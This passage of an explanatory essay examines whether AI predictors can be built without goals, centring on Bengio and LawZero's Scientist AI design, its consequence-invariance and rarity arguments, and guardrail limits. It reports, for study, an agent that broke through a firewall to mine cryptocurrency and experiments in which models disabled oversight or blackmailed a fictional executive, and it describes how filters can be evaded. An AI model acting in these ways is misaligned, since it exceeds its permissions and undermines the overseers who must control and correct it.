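The first step is also open to doubt. By Millidge's reasoning in section 3, a model that imitates ordinary text should give ordinary answers, and few people respond to a question about paperclips with a program that calls a language model. The story's argument is stronger for models trained to give the most effective answer, because that training rewards effective answers even when they differ from what people usually write.

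Modern scaffolds change the second step most, because they automatically run the model's commands, which the user in the story refused to do. Developers can require approval for risky commands or confine the program to an isolated computer, although the incidents in section 8 show that isolation can fail. If the grid operator's software automatically carries out the switches the forecaster recommends, nobody reads the program before it runs.

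## Can a predictor be built so that no goals emerge in it?

A predictor without goals can become part of a system that steers outcomes if engineers retrain it or put it in a scaffold. Keeping a predictor safe therefore requires controlling both how engineers train it and what they connect it to. People proposed building safe predictors long before modern language models existed.

### Oracles, tools and agents

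In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied the oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Its answers influence the people who read them, so an oracle with goals could use its answers to pursue them.

In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI safety researchers had neglected "tool AI". One of his examples was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, but the user does the driving.

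Gwern Branwen replied in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outperform tools. A system that has to wait for a person to approve each step is slower and earns less. An agent can also learn faster, because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Users and developers therefore have good reasons to turn any useful tool into an agent. Developers trained the models in section 8 to complete long tasks with tools, which suggests that Gwern was right about the incentives.

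### Intelligence without a goal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, revived the oracle idea in a form they call Scientist AI. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the power to act) and goal-directedness. They argue that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so removing one should prevent most loss-of-control disasters. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances to reporting probabilities, and is meant to have no goals.

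Limiting affordances gives only partial protection because people act on the probabilities, so most of the protection has to come from removing goals. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. On their account, a classifier that learns from right answers has no preference, but one that counts mistakes about one class twice does. By this test, a load forecaster becomes goal-directed if engineers penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, even though it would not steer anything by Flint's definition. The test is therefore stricter than necessary in some cases, and it is hard to apply to a trained network because nobody can list all the outcomes the network might prefer.

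Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded LawZero to build a predictor in which no goals emerge. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit agency, such as a visible loop that keeps a model acting until it finishes a task, from the implicit agency described in section 8. It traces implicit agency to two stages of training. A model first learns to imitate people who have goals, because it is trained to continue human text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for acting coherently to achieve goals.

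LawZero cites a December 2025 report by Alibaba researchers that one of their AI agents had opened a connection through the company's firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. LawZero also cites experiments in which models disabled oversight or blackmailed a fictional executive, though it concedes that parts of these were contrived. All of these systems were agents or assistants, often with a goal in the prompt, so the cases show that trained agents can adopt harmful subgoals. They don't show which stage of training was responsible, as LawZero acknowledges, or that a pure predictor would do the same.

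### Separating claims from facts

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its core is a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05.

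Before training, a process called contextualisation labels every record in the data. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems are labelled as facts. Nearly everything else is labelled as a communication act, a record that a source made a particular statement at a particular time. A flat-Earth web page therefore enters the data as a true statement about what that page contains. More such pages teach the Predictor about the people who write them, but don't raise the probability it assigns to the Earth being flat.

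The Predictor must also estimate whether each claim is true. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. For a record of the form "someone wrote X", these must include "X is true". Suppose someone writes in a manual that a certain power line can safely carry 5 per cent more than its rated load. The Predictor initially gives this claim a 50 per cent probability, and a manual would include it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 30 per cent of the time if it were false. The Predictor uses the statement as evidence instead of imitating it, and raises the probability to 75 per cent.

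Contextualisation is meant to prevent the problem with simulated characters in section 5. An operator can ask whether a switch will overload the southern lines, instead of asking for the next line in a log whose writer may not care about an overload. But Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor could still recover ordinary next-word predictions, and so imitate the writer, because "the next word in this log is 'disconnect'" is also a statement with a probability. Contextualisation changes which question people normally ask, but it doesn't stop them from asking for the next word.

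It also relies on statements keeping their ordinary meaning when nobody can check them. Engineers can check a forecast of tomorrow's load, but rarely a statement about somebody's intentions. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to settle on a single consistent meaning because that meaning explains many records at once, across paraphrases, translations and sources. They present this as an assumption to test. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, and he named the possibility that these meanings drift.

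### A target that has no stake in the answer

Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs (the prior) and the data:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Here P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records, x is the context and y is the statement in question. The posterior averages over every theory that could explain the data, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit well. Suppose two theories are equally simple and fit the grid's records equally well. A switch has a 90 per cent chance of causing an overload under one theory and a 2 per cent chance under the other. Ordinary training might settle on either. The posterior gives 46 per cent, which should make an operator cautious.

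Preferring simpler theories can also remove that caution. Bengio and colleagues favour a prior in which each extra bit in a theory's description halves its weight. They use this to argue against theories with hidden goals, because ten bits of "agentic instructions" would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. But if the theory that predicts the overload takes ten more bits to state, the posterior probability of an overload falls from 46 to about 2.1 per cent. The number of bits depends on the language used to write the theories, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the choice of language is an important question.

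Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because the prior and the data determine it completely, so it doesn't depend on what would happen if people heard it. The posterior can still be wrong. They require a training loss whose only minimum is the posterior, and they assume that with enough computation the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people will ask. Given this assumption, they prove that confident errors become vanishingly rare. For example, the Predictor would hardly ever give a probability above 99 per cent when the posterior was below 98 per cent.

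### Training that never rewards a consequence

The most important restriction is consequence-invariance. Nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers cause, or are expected to cause, in the world. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning on real outcomes. It also excludes keeping whichever saved version was most accurate in use, which can favour forecasts that make the world more predictable (see section 9). The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, as long as those effects never change its training.

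Bengio and colleagues define this property with symmetries. Imagine swapping possible futures in a way that leaves the past and the prior unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answer to a question before the swap as to the corresponding question after it:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx),

where Q is the predictor and σ is the swap. They prove that the posterior has this property.

In their example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and its chance of going up equals the published forecast, provided the forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent. Any forecast in that range is therefore self-fulfilling. A predictor with a hidden goal of bringing the number to 10 could forecast 75 per cent whenever the number is below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it is above. The process works the same way if up and down are swapped, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 75 per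 cent at 5 must forecast 25 per cent at −5. The predictor with the hidden goal forecasts 75 per cent at both, so it is not consequence-invariant.

But a predictor that pushes the number towards zero obeys the rule, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues can exclude this too in a version where the number moves around a circle from a random starting point. They do not analyse how many useful symmetries a realistic world has. A blackout is not the mirror image of a normal evening, so it is unclear how much this definition would rule out on an electricity grid. They also apply the definition to the training process, because a half-trained network will inevitably make lopsided errors. They admit that the definition is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

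Consequence-invariance covers only one training run. The outcomes of published forecasts may enter the dataset for the next run as ordinary records. Repeated retraining of this kind can settle on one self-confirming forecast among several (section 9). If developers also keep the training methods that did best in deployment, the developers are themselves selecting for consequences.

The table lists the main routes to unintended goals and how the design tries to close each one.

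| Route | What is meant to close it |
|---|---|
| Imitating people who have goals | Labels that separate claims from facts |
| Earning reward by influencing users or events | Training on fixed data, with no feedback from deployment |
| Choosing among several forecasts that would all come true | Explicit rules in code that people can audit |
| Carrying a plan from one question to the next | No memory between questions |
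| Acquiring a goal by accident | An argument that such predictors are rare |

### Are goal-seeking predictors rare?

Bengio uses the game of Go to illustrate the argument about rarity. If only one move in a hundred is good at each of 100 turns, a player choosing at random has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of choosing a good move every time. A predictor that biased its answers to gain power would need a similarly long series of well-chosen errors, so such predictors make up a tiny share of all possible predictors.

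Bengio and colleagues give an even more extreme figure for a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. The Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 replies in total, to let the chatbot seriously harm them all. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

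Rarity alone doesn't settle the matter. Winning ways to play Go are just as rare among the networks AlphaGo's training could have produced, yet training found one because reward pointed towards it. The main theorem therefore has two factors:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group Predictors by their loss, which measures how far their answers differ overall from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion, but with the same R and a C of 10¹², the theorem would guarantee nothing.

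The proof takes only a few lines, so the real argument is about whether the two factors are small. For R, the question is how independent a network's errors are. In a simplified case, Bengio and colleagues treat a Predictor's errors as a random direction in a space with d dimensions, m of which matter for harm. The share of Predictors in which at least a fraction v of the squared error falls on those m dimensions is at most

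exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v/u) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − u))]),

where u = m/d and v is larger than u. Suppose 1 per cent of the dimensions matter for harm, and a Predictor is dangerous if 5 per cent of its error falls on them. With 10,000 dimensions the bound is roughly 10⁻⁹⁰, but with 100 it is about 13 per cent.

A network uses the same internal machinery to answer an astronomical number of possible questions, so its errors may vary in far fewer independent ways than there are questions. In Wang and colleagues' experiments (section 8), strengthening one feature in GPT-4o changed its answers on many unrelated subjects, which supports this concern. A single internal feature that made every risk look smaller could produce all 10,000 chatbot errors at once. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can fail if harmful errors line up with directions that many networks share.

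For C, they argue that consequence-invariant training has no signal towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only if they happened to correlate with something it does reward. This is a good reason to expect training not to search for a way to seize power, but it offers less protection against simpler biases. For example, a network might save capacity by treating all small risks as zero, which would barely reduce its accuracy on most questions. It would then consistently underestimate harm without having any goal. Bengio and colleagues require training to give some minimum weight to questions about harm, which should penalise this bias more heavily.

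An internal optimiser might also remain in the weights, giving coherent explanations while lowering the harm estimates that matter. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would either appear in the Explainer's statements or increase the loss, in which case their theorem covers it. They concede that some of what a network represents might never appear in words.

Neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice. Red teams could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would be only weak evidence for the claim. Random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them reveals almost nothing about the accurate ones. The volume estimates in section 3 might help, but that section also found that counting possible functions is a poor guide to which one training will find. This applies equally to counts that seem reassuring.

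### Questions unlike the training data

The posterior assigns a probability to any consistent question, including questions about grids that nobody has built. Bengio and colleagues propose using the world model to generate synthetic examples of rare situations, so that training covers more than the historical record. They also argue that their approach turns generalising to deployment into an optimisation problem, because the same posterior is both the training target and the standard for judging what happens in use.

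But Bengio and colleagues' convergence assumption takes for granted that optimisation also succeeds on unfamiliar questions. The assumption concerns the share of questions people ask, not every question, so like the averages in section 2, it allows serious errors on rare ones, such as those operators ask in a heatwave with two lines out. Bengio and colleagues accept that a trained network may be overconfident on some rare questions, and describe fast neural predictions as potentially brittle outside the training distribution.

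Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system extra time on difficult questions, estimating its likely error and using stricter thresholds when that error is large. These measures help only if the system can detect when its answers are unreliable. They compare searching for theories to searching for mountains with only an altimeter. A searcher who has not visited every spot may have missed a mountain, and an estimate of the remaining error could miss it too.

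The posterior might also fail to reflect a real hazard. The theorem measures danger by the probabilities in Pₙ, not by what would really happen. If nothing in the data suggests that the southern data centres could overload the lines, a Predictor whose answers lead to that overload does not count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

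### When the safe answer is no answer

An honest answer can also help someone do harm, so the design adds a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that the procedure will work and a 30 per cent chance that telling the user will lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction".

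The guardrail withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of a disaster by a threshold α or more, where the odds are p/(1 − p). Suppose α is 0.05 and 100 answers each raise the log-odds by 0.04, so the guardrail approves them all. If the effects add up, the odds grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the probability of a disaster rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the whole series of approved answers is safe when the Predictor matches the posterior exactly.

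They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. This is usually true for a question about toxins, but grid operators with two power lines out of service must act within minutes, and they are most likely to get no prediction in an emergency that the data hardly cover. Bengio and colleagues say that such settings need a separate analysis, and that an agent would need a safe default action.

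Guardrails also face a computational limit. In July 2025, Sarah Ball, Greg Gluch and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Roughly, an attacker can hide a request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. Bengio and colleagues had already required the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards. That addresses the worst mismatch between filter and model, but the guardrail then takes a lot of compute to run, and a guardrail for the strongest agents needs a Predictor as capable as they are.

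### Forecasts that ignore themselves

One way to stop a predictor from exploiting its influence is to ask it what would happen if nobody ever read its answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest such questions, for instance by assuming that the system deletes the answer immediately. But people do read the answer, and their reactions can make it wrong, as with the traffic forecasts in section 9.

The 2026 design avoids this by treating a published forecast as an action with effects. Code outside the network asks the Predictor what the probability would be if it published each possible value q, and looks for a value that remains correct:

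q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where "do" means that someone sets the published value by choice. In the bank example from section 9, 10, 60 and 90 per cent all satisfy this. An explicit rule then chooses among them, for example by taking the one with the lowest predicted harm, which would be 10 per cent. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the forecast that commits least about the future.

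This rule makes the forecast consistent with its own effects, but a system that publishes 10 per cent because it expects fewer bank runs is choosing an outcome. Bengio and colleagues accept this because people can read and audit the rule, unlike a preference hidden in the weights. The rule still depends on accurate answers about forecasts that nobody publishes. Those answers are hard to check, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. If no value satisfies the equation, the system can only choose one that comes close.

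### Putting the predictor inside an agent

Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could still build an agent around the Predictor with a scaffold like the one in section 5, by repeatedly asking the Predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal. They grant that a system can be agentic even if its Predictor is not, and they exclude such systems from their guarantee.

Fornasiere and colleagues propose keeping any agency in code that people can inspect, with the Predictor checking each action. They would also restrict access, let the public ask only about facts, not about how agents behave, and have another copy of the system block harmful requests. These restrictions could work for a service that LawZero controls, but not for a copy held by someone who wants an agent. Bengio and colleagues say technical measures are not enough here and call for laws and treaties as well.

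The Scientist AI proposal also partly answers Gwern's argument that tools learn more slowly because they can't choose their own data. A Scientist AI could work out which experiment would best distinguish the leading theories, and humans could then run it. This would give scientists much of the benefit of an agent that chooses its own data. It wouldn't help a company that wants software to finish a job unsupervised, the kind of use for which Gwern expected commercial pressure to be strongest.

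### How much of it exists

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it and does not settle the exact training loss. The nearest working systems are smaller neural networks called GFlowNets, cited by Bengio and colleagues, which learn to propose theories in proportion to their posterior probability. Researchers have used them to recover causal models in narrow domains, where each theory is short, but have not yet shown that the method scales to anything like a general account of the world.

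Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components. LawZero plans to train the full Predictor from scratch, because if it started from a language model already trained to imitate people, their goals might carry over into the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper early test, which is to train an existing language model further on contextualised data with the new objective and see whether it becomes safer and more accurate.
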